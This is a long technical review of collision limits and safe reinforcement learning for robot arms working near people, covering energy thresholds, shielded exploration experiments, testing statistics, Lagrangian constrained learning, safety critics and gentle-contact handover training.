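A quick way to check a robot against the table is to count all its kinetic energy as if the body absorbed it:

E = ½m_R·v²

The collision model predicts this for a clamped body part. It overstates the energy for one that is free to move, so the prediction is conservative in that case.

The Schunk arm has a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms, so at 0.25 metres per second its kinetic energy is ½ × 4.26 × 0.25², or about 0.13 joules. This is well below the limits for blunt contact with the hand and chest, but slightly above the 0.11-joule limit for the face and more than six times the 0.02 joules allowed for a hand clamped under an edge.

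The choice of 0.25 metres per second has a basis in the draft standard. Thumm and colleagues describe its reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below this speed as safe if the robot has only blunt surfaces. They reject this mode as a general guarantee of safety because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and a light one with a sharp tool can cut a person.

At 1 metre per second the arm carries about 2.1 joules, which is more than every limit in the table. Turning the formula round gives the highest speed that each limit allows:

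| Contact | Energy limit (J) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Free hand, edge | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Face, blunt | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Clamped hand, edge | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The full collision model is more lenient when the hand can move. At 1 metre per second, if only the 0.6-kilogram hand recoils, the tissue absorbs 0.26 joules, about half the blunt limit. If the forearm moves with the hand, for a total of 2.6 kilograms, the tissue absorbs 0.81 joules, which exceeds the limit. If the hand is trapped, the tissue absorbs the full 2.1 joules. A controller cannot predict how stiffly the worker will hold their arm, which is a good reason to use the cautious version.

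### Weak points in the limits

The specification estimates a robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. This gives the same answer in every posture, although an arm is much harder to push back in some positions than in others. The more accurate reflected mass in a direction u is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The matrix M describes how hard each joint is to accelerate, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm moves. For a Franka Emika arm in the posture that Kirschner and colleagues tested, the specification's estimate was 5.5 kilograms and the reflected mass was 2.9 kilograms. An estimate that is too high only slows the robot down, but in postures where the estimate is too low, the robot may hit someone harder than the limit allows. The better formula avoids this error, but it needs an accurate model of the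 arm and of any object in the gripper.

The formula can mispredict the force even when it uses the right mass. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that imitated a trapped hand, at speeds that the formula predicted would produce about 280 newtons. The measured force ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, depending on the robot and where it struck. When they used the reflected mass for the Franka arm, the formula allowed a higher speed and the force reached 413 newtons. For a trapped back, the measured forces were lower than predicted, at 147 to 311 newtons instead of 420.

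The researchers concluded that engineers should not use the formula to estimate such impacts on the hand. The blocks in the model coast into each other, but a real arm's motors may keep pushing until the controller detects the contact. The result depends on how sensitive that detection is and how quickly the arm can brake.

Kirschner and colleagues also found that the specification's wording could lead to dangerous mistakes. It uses "transient" to mean both that a contact is short and that the body part can move away. When a robot briefly traps a hand and then retreats, the contact is short but the hand cannot move away. An engineer who classed this contact as transient and used the ordinary mass of a hand would calculate a permitted speed of about 1.25 metres per second. The team did not test the contact at that speed because they expected the force to exceed 500 newtons, the most their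 device could take.

The alternative is to measure the forces directly, which is slow. The team estimates that testing three contact points for two body parts takes more than five hours, and engineers have to repeat the tests whenever the installation changes. This is inconvenient for an arm that follows a fixed path, but a much bigger problem for one that explores, because it could touch someone at almost any point, speed and posture within its reach.

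The limits for people are uncertain too. A sample of a hundred healthy adults cannot represent everyone who might stand near a robot, especially children and people with fragile skin. Thumm and colleagues note that the results of later pain studies vary widely. Some of the newer experiments that Zanella and colleagues review use real impacts instead of slow pressing, and others distinguish the point where pain begins from the most pain a person can bear. These studies report a range across people instead of one number. According to the specification, its values come from limited data and may change.

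A more basic objection is that pain is the wrong thing to measure. Industrial risk assessments are meant to establish how severe an injury could be, and Kirschner and colleagues argue that pain thresholds do not show this. Zanella and colleagues defend the thresholds as a cautious substitute, since pressure normally causes pain before it causes injury. They add that the alternatives are poor, because most injury data come from crash-test dummies, cadavers and reconstructed accidents, which provide much more information about skull fractures than about bruises.

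That defence is convincing for blunt contact but does not cover sharp objects, for which no international standard sets a force limit. Thumm and colleagues interpret the drop tests as showing that the blunt limits are too high to prevent skin damage from a sharp shape, and the table supports this. The limit for a clamped hand is 0.49 joules from a blunt surface, almost 25 times the limit for an edge.

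The pig experiments are a reasonable start on filling this gap, but they cannot replace human data. Slaughterhouses treat the pigs' skin with heat, which toughens it, and the skin is 1 to 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand. Dead tissue also cannot show bruising reliably, and Kirschner and colleagues repeated each drop-test condition only three times. They expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's, so the true limits could be lower than those in the table.

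All these limits also apply to single collisions. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standards do not cover strain from prolonged or repeated contact. A robot that practises the same task thousands of times could touch the same worker often, with each contact within its limit.

### What accident records show

Robots occasionally kill people at work. In *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths, or between one and two a year. In most cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Calculating a death rate would also require knowing how many hours people spent near robots.

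Lighter arms are more likely to hurt a hand than to kill someone, so deaths are a poor guide to their risk. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed severe robot injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator. Kirschner and colleagues cite that study and German accident statistics to support the view that injuries to hands and fingers are more likely around robots than injuries to the head, neck or chest. This is why much of the recent testing has concentrated on hands.

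None of these records concern learning robots, so they cannot show whether a robot that explores near people is more or less dangerous than one that repeats a programmed path.

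## Why a nearby person rules out unconstrained exploration

The case against unconstrained exploration near people depends on an argument and a few experiments. The argument has five premises:

1. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is harmful until it has tried that action or something like it.
2. Its actions are most random early in training, when it knows least.
3. A person nearby moves unpredictably and within the robot's reach.
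4. Nobody can undo an injury.
5. The person has not agreed to be a source of training data.

If these claims are true, a robot should not carry out every action its learning program proposes while someone is within reach. This does not rule out constrained exploration near people.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that later successes can make up for a mistake. They build this into their methods by limiting how bad a single reward can be, by resetting the environment after each episode, or by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that such assumptions fail when a single action can do permanent damage. If a robot crushes someone's finger, an engineer cannot undo the injury by resetting the workbench, as they could if the robot had dropped a part.

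Liaw and Plaut illustrate the problem with two untried actions, one with an unlimited reward and one with an unlimited loss. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so the learner can only guess. Their own model gives the learner a safe alternative. In each situation x it can abstain, which always scores 0, or act, which scores at most 1 but could lose any amount. The distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar the situation is, and L limits how quickly the score can change from one situation to a similar one. One possibility within these limits is that acting scores

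r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖

A learner that always acts the first time then has an expected loss, relative to the best choice, of at least L·E‖x‖ − 1, where E‖x‖ is the average unfamiliarity. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make that average infinite, the expected loss from the first action is also infinite.

No robot arm can do infinite damage, so this result does not apply literally. The more useful finding is that a cautious learner can succeed. Liaw and Plaut designed one that acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and proved that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero for any fixed mix of situations. However, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation, so it would mean little for an arm that has to track six joints and a worker's hands.

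Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a more pessimistic theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It applies to agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If no course of action gives near-perfect rewards forever, then any given event will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. That event could be the agent's own destruction, as in the title, or a robot arm breaking a worker's wrist.

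The theorem concerns an agent that has an unlimited future and rules nothing out in advance. A robot arm that trains for a few days on one task is far from those conditions, so the theorem is better evidence against requiring a robot to learn everything by experience than against any particular training run.

A learner can ask for help instead of exploring without constraints. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, a learner either keeps consulting a mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, though, the learner can ask less and less often.

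Trying a harmful action once may not be enough to learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. They gave some agents a large penalty for each catastrophe but did not block the actions that caused it. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, yet the catastrophes never stopped, because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned and had to cause more of them to relearn it. These were 2017 algorithms playing games, and newer ones may forget less. But a robot arm with the same weakness would have to hit a worker again from time to time to relearn to avoid it.

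All of this applies to a learner that starts out knowing very little. The engineers already know that the arm must not hit the worker, and they can calculate where the arm will move next. As Liaw and Plaut note, the problem disappears if the learner knows the exact safety rule beforehand. The first premise is therefore a good reason to give the robot that knowledge before it starts exploring.

### An arm that kept hitting a simulated person

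Random actions are risky around unpredictable people because a person's hand can move a long way between two of the robot's decisions. Safety calculations often assume that a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed, the worker's hand could travel 20 centimetres in the tenth of a second between two actions at the workbench, so an action that was safe when the policy chose it may become dangerous before the arm finishes it.

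*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) gives the most direct measurement of the result. Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint arm mounted on a table and a person who walks up to the table and makes a wrenching motion. The person's movements came from a recording of a real human. In each episode, the researchers shifted the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and delayed the recording by up to a second, so that the arm could not memorise it.

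The arm had to move its joints to a target position. Its policy observed the joints, the target and the positions of the person's head and wrists, and chose a new intermediate position up to five times a second. The reward was 0 for reaching the target and −1 for every other step. An episode ended when the arm reached the target, collided with something, or had taken 100 steps (about 20 seconds). The policy learned through Soft Actor-Critic. Training also used copies of the arm's attempts, relabelled as if a position it had reached had been the target, so that the policy could learn from failures.

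Thumm and Althoff trained one agent with no protection and another with a shield, which let a motion run only after verifying that the arm could stop before the person could reach it. Training lasted 6,000 episodes and began with 5,000 uniformly random actions, or up to 17 minutes of movement. They ran one experiment with random targets and another in which the person stood in the shortest path, so the arm had to go around or wait.

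| Experiment | Agent | Episodes in which the moving arm hit the person | Success at reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Unprotected | About 20% | About 65% by the end |
| Random targets | Protected | None | About 65% by the end |
| Person in the way | Unprotected | Almost all in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | Did not learn to get round the person |
| Person in the way | Protected | None | Learned to go round the person |

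With random targets, a 20% collision rate over 6,000 episodes amounts to about 1,200 collisions. Even with the protected agent, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of episodes. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the path.

The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly when the targets were random, but it did much better when the person was in the way. Thumm and Althoff attribute the better result to the shield preventing collisions that would have ended the episode early, since an agent that hits the person in nearly every attempt rarely gets to explore the space beyond them.

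These percentages would not carry over directly to a real workbench. The simulated person never reacted to the robot, whereas a real worker would dodge some blows but might also flinch into others. All the human movement came from one recording. The study counted collisions without measuring their force, so some of the 1,200 might have been harmless. The unprotected agent's reward also included no penalty for hitting someone. The researchers tried adding a large penalty, and they tried letting the agent act up to 250 times a second, but neither change improved training.

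Even with these reservations, the experiment supports the argument well, because the collisions continued after the random opening phase. After thousands of attempts, the unprotected agent still hit the person in a quarter of the episodes in which the person was in the way.

### How much testing would be enough

Testing the arm at the workbench for a long time without it hitting anyone may not be enough to show that it is safe.

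Suppose every episode has the same probability p of a collision, whatever happened in the others. The probability of n episodes in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the engineer needs a run so long that a robot with a rate of p would get through it by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The table applies it to an arm that makes one attempt every 20 seconds, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift.

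| Collision rate to rule out | Collision-free episodes needed | Continuous testing time | How often the arm would hit someone at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.7 hours | 14 times a shift |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 hours | 1.4 times a shift |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 days | Once every 7 shifts |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.9 years | Once every 694 shifts |

A single collision during the test raises the number of episodes needed from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

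By this rule, the protected agent's 6,000 episodes without a collision in one experiment show only that its collision rate was probably below 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the arm would still hit someone every day or two. The stronger reason to trust the shield is the proof behind it, which is valid as long as its assumptions about human speed and sensor accuracy are true.

The calculation also assumes that the robot's policy stays the same, but every learning update changes it. A thousand safe episodes last week are therefore weak evidence about the policy running today. The engineer could freeze the policy and test it, but the result would apply only to the frozen policy, not to the training that produced it.

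The test also needs a person or a dummy at the bench. Using a person exposes them to the risk the test is supposed to measure. A dummy avoids this but does not reach for tools or flinch. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues considered simulation infeasible for many tasks involving people because it is hard to predict how someone will change their strategy in response to a machine.

Testing is much better at showing that a robot is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. For example, an arm that hits someone in 20% of episodes has about a 1% chance of completing 20 episodes without a collision.

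### How people react to an unpredictable robot

A robot can endanger someone without touching them, by making them jump. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Expectable Motion Unit* with 29 people and a light Franka Emika arm. Each person sat answering a quiz on a tablet while the arm moved nearby. The arm then approached and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another. Two people checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise.

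Participants showed significantly more of these signs the first time the arm approached, when they were not expecting it, than on the five later approaches. This is a problem for exploration because people can get used to a movement they have seen before, but an exploring arm keeps making new ones.

The team then built a controller that slowed the arm as it got closer, to keep such reactions below 15%, and tried it on 11 more people. It worked at distances of 10 centimetres or more. When the arm came right up to the tablet, about 4 centimetres from the person's fingertips, one observer counted reactions in 25% of cases and the other in 50%. The arm was moving at only 3 centimetres per second, far too slow for a blunt contact to hurt anyone. These figures overstate how often people made a dangerous movement, because the observers counted blinks and raised eyebrows as well as jerks of the head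 and body, but a single jerk could injure a worker who is holding a blade or a hot part.

Erratic motion also makes it harder to work with a robot. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was going for and fetch the matching ingredients. The researchers compared three kinds of motion:

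- "functional" motion, which avoided obstacles but could twist and turn in odd ways
- "predictable" motion, which took an efficient path
- "legible" motion, which exaggerated the path to make the goal obvious

People took significantly longer to identify the cup with functional motion than with the other two, and they rated functional motion lower on trust and on safety and comfort. Some leaned back or reached around the arm. A few thought the robot was searching for something or trying to trick them.

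Most of the participants were more relaxed than Dragan and colleagues expected. They kept working while the arm moved erratically beside them, and their main complaint was about coordination, not safety. The researchers suggested that people may trust a robot too much in a laboratory. For safety, this is at least as worrying as fear, because someone who trusts an erratic arm will stay within its reach.

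Other studies mostly agree that unpredictability has drawbacks, although they disagree about what those are. In a virtual-reality experiment by Koppenborg and colleagues, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, people performed worse when the robot's path was less predictable and were more anxious when it moved faster. The review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* concluded that unpredictability can reduce trust or increase anxiety, and that both very high and very low trust can lead to unintended behaviour.

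Little of this evidence is known to come from workers. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies with 1,031 participants, of whom only 61 were identifiably workers. Only two of the studies took place in real workplaces. Someone who spends every day next to a robot arm might react differently from most of these participants, because they might get used to it or become careless.

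People's reactions also affect what the robot learns. In *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, people who trusted the robot less moved their hands more slowly and gripped harder when the robot passed them an object. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* found that a robot's mistakes lowered trust even when people recovered from most of them. An arm that alarms a worker early in training will therefore collect data on a wary person, and the policy it learns may not suit that person once they relax.

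Engineers also cannot count on people to notice in time that something has gone wrong. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session in which someone accidentally replayed one robot's recorded movements on another robot that had less room around it. A forty-second video shows the people present gradually realising that the arm was moving strangely. They exchanged glances and made concerned noises before anyone pressed the emergency button. These people had some idea of how the arm should move. Strange movements are normal for an exploring arm, so a dangerous one is even harder to recognise.

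### What the person has agreed to

The people in these experiments were volunteers. Dragan and colleagues obtained informed consent from their participants. Kirschner and colleagues told theirs that the robot would be moving, and a university ethics commission approved the study. The worker at the bench has agreed to work next to a machine, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to let it try out movements on them.

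The premise that the worker has not consented is the easiest of the five to remove, because the engineers could ask for permission. But permission would not reduce the force of a collision, and an employee may find it difficult to refuse. The lack of consent matters more as an answer to the claim that the benefits of learning justify the risk, because the company and its future customers get most of the benefit while the worker risks a hand injury.

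Asking is also impractical when a mobile robot shares a corridor or pavement with passers-by. These encounters affect people even when nothing goes wrong. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (Gupta, Shin and colleagues, 2024) measured heart activity and skin conductance and found that people were more stressed when they met a four-legged robot than at rest, and even more stressed when they met several.

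### Objections

Many, though not all, of the exploratory actions of a light, padded arm with limited force are harmless. If the arm moves slowly and has only blunt surfaces, it can stay within the energy limits for a hand or chest, so a rule against all exploration would be hard to defend.

But a cap on speed or force is itself a constraint on exploration, so the objection does not support unconstrained exploration. The cap also has to account for what the arm is holding and whether the arm could trap a hand. The startle experiment shows that people still jump even when the arm is moving too slowly to hurt them on contact.

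Another objection is that people routinely accept small risks from cars, ladders and ordinary factory machines, so it is unreasonable to demand perfect safety from a robot that learns. Thumm and Althoff are open to this objection when they write that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable around humans. That is too strict as a general rule, since power and force limiting, for example, deliberately allows gentle contact.

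The comparison with everyday risks still does little to justify unconstrained exploration. People can weigh the risk of driving because they know roughly how large it is, whereas the risk from a policy that changes with every update is very hard to estimate. The only direct measurement here is a collision in one episode out of five, which is not small. A risk is also easier to justify when avoiding it would mean giving up a lot. In the random-target experiment, the protected arm reached its targets about as often as the unprotected one, so the extra collisions brought almost no benefit. Protection may hinder the arm more on a real, crowded workbench, which would create a trade-off in deciding how tight the constraint should be.

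The strongest objection is that robots can learn some skills only with people. Gu and colleagues note that training for human–robot collaboration typically involves several people, and that programs trained by playing with copies of themselves do not perform very well with human partners. One proposed remedy, which trains a program with a population of simulated partners, had been tested only in a virtual game. If simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, a ban on exploring near people would prevent robots from learning these skills well.

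This is a good argument against a ban, but not for leaving the robot unconstrained. It also shows that the choice of constraint matters. The 2022 shield stops the arm before a person can reach it, so an arm with that shield could never practise placing a part in the worker's open hand. To learn a handover, it would need a constraint that allows gentle contact with the worker.

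## Penalties and risk budgets in the learning objective

The simplest way to teach the arm at the workbench not to hit the worker is to take away points when it does. The engineers define a *cost*, c, which is 1 at the step when the arm hits someone and 0 at every other step. They subtract it from the reward with a weight w:

r′ = r − wc

The weight is the penalty for one collision. A penalty changes what the arm learns but blocks no actions, so exploration remains unconstrained.

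### Setting the size of the penalty

Suppose the arm can reach the tray by two routes. The direct route takes 50 steps and hits the worker in 20% of episodes, while a detour takes 100 steps and never hits anyone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery is worth 0.605 by the direct route and 0.366 by the detour. If a collision does not end the episode and the penalty is not discounted, the direct route scores higher on average whenever

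0.605 − 0.2w > 0.366, or w < 1.195

If the arm hit the worker in only 1% of episodes on the direct route, the penalty would have to be about 24 to make the detour worthwhile. The right penalty therefore depends on how often the arm would hit the worker on that route, which the engineers do not know until the arm has tried it.

A large penalty can cause a different problem by training the arm not to move. Early in training, the arm might deliver a part in 5% of attempts and hit someone in 2%. With a penalty of 24, its average score would be about −0.46, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never moving.

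Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a fixed penalty weight could be too low or too high for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1 it accumulated very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a simulated drone that learned from recorded data. Under each of three cost limits, three of the five fixed weights produced policies that exceeded the limit. The other two weights were heavy enough to keep the cost below a tenth of the limit, but they reduced the reward.

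### Choosing a collision rate instead of a penalty

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the engineers choose the collision rate they will accept, and the program adjusts the penalty to reach it. The learner has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

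OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated test tasks for such methods, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the fine rises until the car meets the required collision rate.

Keeping the cost separate from the reward also makes the cost reusable across tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product provides little information about how to assemble another.

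The engineers have to define the cost carefully. If the cost counts every step of contact, an arm that leans on the worker for a second is recorded as ten collisions. If the program discounts costs in the same way as rewards, as Achiam and colleagues do, a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a collision. A policy could then hit someone late in the attempt about seven times as often as the limit appears to allow. The examples below count each collision once and do not discount it.

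### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve this problem is to combine the reward and the cost into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the penalty, and the program changes it during training. One round goes like this:

1. The arm runs a batch of episodes, and the program records the rewards and costs.
2. The program updates two critics. One predicts future reward and the other predicts future cost.
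3. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost.
4. It compares the average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. While the arm has more collisions than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for each collision increases. Once the number of collisions is below the limit, λ falls.

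The two routes at the workbench show what this can lead to. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, each round has 100 episodes, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. For simplicity, assume the arm always takes the higher-scoring route and has exactly the average number of collisions.

| Round | Route | Collisions per round | Multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Direct | 20 | 1.33 |
| 8–21 | Detour | 0 | 1.19 |
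| 22 | Direct | 20 | 1.38 |
| 23–41 | Detour | 0 | 1.19 |
| 42 | Direct | 20 | 1.38 |

The arm hits the worker 140 times before the penalty is high enough to change its route. It then settles into a cycle of one round with a policy that hits the worker in a fifth of episodes, followed by 19 rounds with a safe policy. This averages exactly 0.01 collisions per episode, which meets the limit.

A neural network changes more gradually than this imaginary learner, but its training oscillates too. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) likened the ordinary update to integral control, in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors. Such a controller reacts late and then overshoots. They damped the oscillations by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change.

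*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) found that training a simulated car to press buttons while avoiding hazards still exceeded the cost limit about 90% of the time with the ordinary method, 85% with the 2020 correction and 50% with a newer controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe oscillations when a network learns a separate multiplier for every state, and reduces them with an extra quadratic penalty and a different way of training that network.

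Starting with a high multiplier is not a reliable remedy. When Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 at the start of training on two simple tasks, the agent satisfied the constraint but could earn much less reward. They also argued that once the multiplier has fallen, the agent may learn a new behaviour that raises the cost faster than the multiplier can rise again. This happened with their four-legged robot, which roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run. A robot arm that learns to move quickly late in training could become dangerous in the same way.

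### What a budget of 0.01 permits

A limit of 0.01 collisions per episode allows 60 collisions over 6,000 episodes, the length of the training runs in Thumm and Althoff's experiment. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,200 their unprotected arm had when its targets were random, but it is still about 14 per shift.

The objective also rewards using the whole budget. In the two-route example, the best policy takes the dangerous, direct route in one episode out of 20, because that route earns more reward and the limit allows it. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, their method drove the cost almost directly to the limit.

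Even 60 collisions is too low an estimate for a learner that starts from scratch. Achiam and colleagues note that the Lagrangian method guarantees only that the policy satisfies the limit once training has converged. The arm in the table has 180 collisions in its first 6,000 episodes, three times the budget. Engineers can avoid many of the early collisions by starting from a cautious policy.

A limit on average risk can also allow the risk to be concentrated in particular situations. If the worker is at the bench in only a tenth of the episodes, an overall limit of 0.01 lets the arm hit them in a tenth of the episodes when they are there. Some episodes can also be very bad even when the average is low. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded safety costs while a simulated car learned to reach a goal among hazards. With one Lagrangian method, the average cost was about 17, but the worst 1% of episodes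 had costs of 64 or more. Another method adds the remaining safety budget to the state so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. On the same task, its average cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was zero.

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes instead of all episodes. This targets rare disasters directly, but McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this approach generally makes exploration so conservative that the learner settles on a poor policy or never reaches its goal.

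A low collision rate is also hard to measure. A policy exactly at the limit of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of completing a batch of 100 episodes without hitting anyone. When that happens, the program lowers the multiplier even though the arm has not become safer.

Setting the limit to zero does not solve these problems. The multiplier would still not rise until the first collision. After that it would rise with each collision and never fall, pushing the arm towards standing still.

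### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, to keep the policy near the limit throughout training. Instead of carrying a multiplier over from one round to the next, CPO calculates a new one at each update and restricts how far the policy can change. They proved that after an update

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

The number δ limits the size of the policy change, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. The guarantee is mathematically sound but far too loose to protect a worker, because even with an ε of 0.001, the bound allows 1.4 collisions above the limit of 0.01, an excess of 140 times the limit.

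CPO did well in its original tests, in which simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. Ray and colleagues then compared it with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on 18 harder navigation tasks. Their results, in which unconstrained PPO scores 1, reversed the earlier ranking:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
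|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents ended close to the cost limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained agents' return. Over the whole of training, they incurred about a quarter of the unconstrained agents' cost, so they learned partly from unsafe actions.

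Robot arms may be particularly difficult for Lagrangian methods. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also found these methods the safest overall, but they struggled to learn the task on simulated arms. In the *Saute RL* tests, none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher, a simple simulated arm.

### Critics that predict danger

A *safety critic* estimates the chance that an action will eventually lead to a failure, so that the program can reject the action before the robot takes it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the formula

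Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A certain collision k steps away gets a value of about γᵏ, so the estimate rises as the danger gets closer. The program blocks any action whose value exceeds a threshold.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", so they first trained the critic where failures were tolerable and then used it on a new task. This substantially reduced falls and dropped objects in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But a critic trained only on the arm's collisions with boxes might misjudge the risk of hitting a worker's hand.

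In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a safety critic and constrained learning to control a six-joint collaborative arm made by Neuromeka, where they work. The constraints covered collisions, gripper speeds above 0.5 metres per second and joint speeds above 80% of the maximum. A conventional controller normally refines the arm's motion for precision, but when the critic's estimate exceeds 0.8, the learned policy takes over and steers the arm away.

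All training took place in simulation. In 50 simulated trials per condition, with the gripper following a target that moved at 0.25 metres per second, the arm never hit a stationary obstacle. It hit 6% of obstacles moving at 0.2 metres per second and 36% of those moving at 0.4. A standard planning method that used learned perception hit 16% and 65%. A worker's hand is usually assumed to move at 2 metres per second, five times the highest obstacle speed tested, so these results do not support relying on the policy alone to protect a person.

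Researchers have also applied constrained learning to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to train one in simulated homes. The trained model's cumulative cost of safety violations was 83.58% lower than that of the best earlier method, and it had slightly higher task success. On the task of finding and fetching an object, the average cost was still 8.1, down from 43.4. The violations included hitting furniture and knocking over fragile items, but none of the listed categories concerned people.

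*ShieldVLA* (2026) cut safety costs by a further 57% on average across five benchmarks. It replaces the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a learned estimate of which states are safe, and trains the robot to pursue reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. Unlike Thumm and Althoff's shield, it does not verify each motion in advance.

### ContactRL: learning to touch a hand gently

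Most methods for planning safe motion treat contact as a failure, which makes them unsuitable for a robot that has to take a screw from someone's palm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small UR3e arm to do this, using a weighted penalty rather than a constraint. Four reward terms encouraged the arm to reach the object, press gently, move smoothly, and take smaller steps near the hand. Contact forces up to 50 newtons earned a bonus, which was larger for gentler contact, and higher forces incurred a penalty.

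The policy was trained in simulation with five sets of reward weights. With only the reaching reward, the arm exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of test episodes. Adding a force penalty reduced this to 13%, but doubling the penalty's weight made the arm too cautious. With all four terms, the rate was 0.2%, so the smoothness and approach terms also helped.

| Method | Task success | Violation rate | Violations reported |
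|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.20% | 1 |
| Soft Actor-Critic with a Lagrangian | 55.60% | 0.20% | 1 |
| CPO | 33.33% | 2.41% | 7 |

ContactRL was no safer than the Lagrangian agent by this measure, but it completed the task much more often. The abstract gives its success rate as 87.7%, which differs slightly from the figure in the results table.

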